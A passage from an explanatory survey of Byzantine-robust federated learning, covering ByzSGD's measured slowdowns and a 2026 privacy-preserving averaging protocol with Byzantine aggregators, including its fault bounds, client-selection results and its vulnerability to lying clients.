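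With ten machines and f = 1, averaging the closest vectors slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7 when all machines had similar data, and considerably more when they did not. The trimmed mean made training more than ten times slower, because reliable broadcast takes many messages. These tests did not measure resistance to attacks.

### Private updates and Byzantine aggregators

Extra servers create a privacy problem because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training examples from an update, and in ByzSGD every server receives every worker's gradient. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which the servers, called aggregators, learn only sums of updates.

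Hiding updates in sums normally requires the aggregators to reach consensus on one set of clients. Otherwise, if one aggregator learned the sum for hospitals 1 to 10 and another the sum for hospitals 1 to 9, they could subtract to obtain hospital 10's update. Del Pozzo and colleagues avoid the need for consensus with a public shuffling function that divides the clients into separate clusters, one per aggregator. The function uses only the round number, so everyone can compute the assignment independently.

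1. Each client trains, adds a little noise to its update and hides the result under a random mask. It splits the mask into encrypted shares, one for each aggregator, and sends everything to its cluster's aggregator.
2. That aggregator selects a fixed number of clients, favouring those it has included least often, and forwards their shares.
3. The other aggregators add up the shares they receive and return only the totals. With $n_s-f_s$ totals, the first aggregator can remove the combined mask from the sum of the updates, but it never learns an individual mask.
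4. Each aggregator averages the results of $n_s-f_s$ clusters and updates its model. At least $n_s-f_s$ aggregators must sign the new model before clients accept it, so a Byzantine aggregator cannot substitute one of its own.

Aggregators may average different clusters, so their models can differ. The protocol never forces the models to match, and relies on reshuffling the clients each round to mix the updates.

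The protocol needs $n_s>3f_s$, again so that any two groups of $n_s-f_s$ aggregators share an honest member. A Byzantine aggregator could request two sums for its cluster that differ by one client. Each sum takes $n_s-f_s$ shares, at least $n_s-2f_s$ of them from honest aggregators, and an honest aggregator provides a share only once per cluster and round. With four aggregators and $f_s=1$, the two sums would need shares from at least four honest aggregators, but there are only three.

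Up to h clients may crash, and the protocol requires $n_w>4h$. This is more than crashes alone would require, because the selection must also give slow clients a fair chance. In simulations, the $n_w-2h$ fastest clients took part equally often. With 1,000 clients and h = 249, that is only 502 clients. The formal problem avoids having to account for the other 498 by assuming that any 502 clients have the same best model, a redundancy condition much like Gupta and Vaidya's.

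Del Pozzo and colleagues tested the selection rule with 1,500 clients, half of them slow. CIFAR-5m is a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10.

| Data held by the slow half | Measure | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only classes 5 to 9 | MNIST accuracy | about 50% | 98.0% |
| Only classes 5 to 9 | CIFAR-5m accuracy | about 45% | about 72% |
| 90% of all examples | Rounds to 95% accuracy on MNIST | 158 | 24 |
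| 90% of all examples | CIFAR-5m accuracy | 73.4% | 82.6% |

When the slow half held only 10% of the examples, the rule made training slightly slower. All these tests used a single honest aggregator and no privacy noise, so they show the value of including slow clients but not how well the protocol handles Byzantine aggregators. In separate tests with noise, tolerating more Byzantine aggregators lowered accuracy because clients had to add more noise to maintain the same level of privacy.

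The protocol assumes that clients may crash but never lie, and it averages their updates without filtering. The signatures prove only that the aggregators combined the updates correctly, so one lying hospital could steer the model, and the masks would hide which one it was. Replacing the average of the clusters with a median would not be enough, because the liars could be in every cluster. If the 40 hospitals formed four clusters of ten, ten liars would usually be spread over all four.
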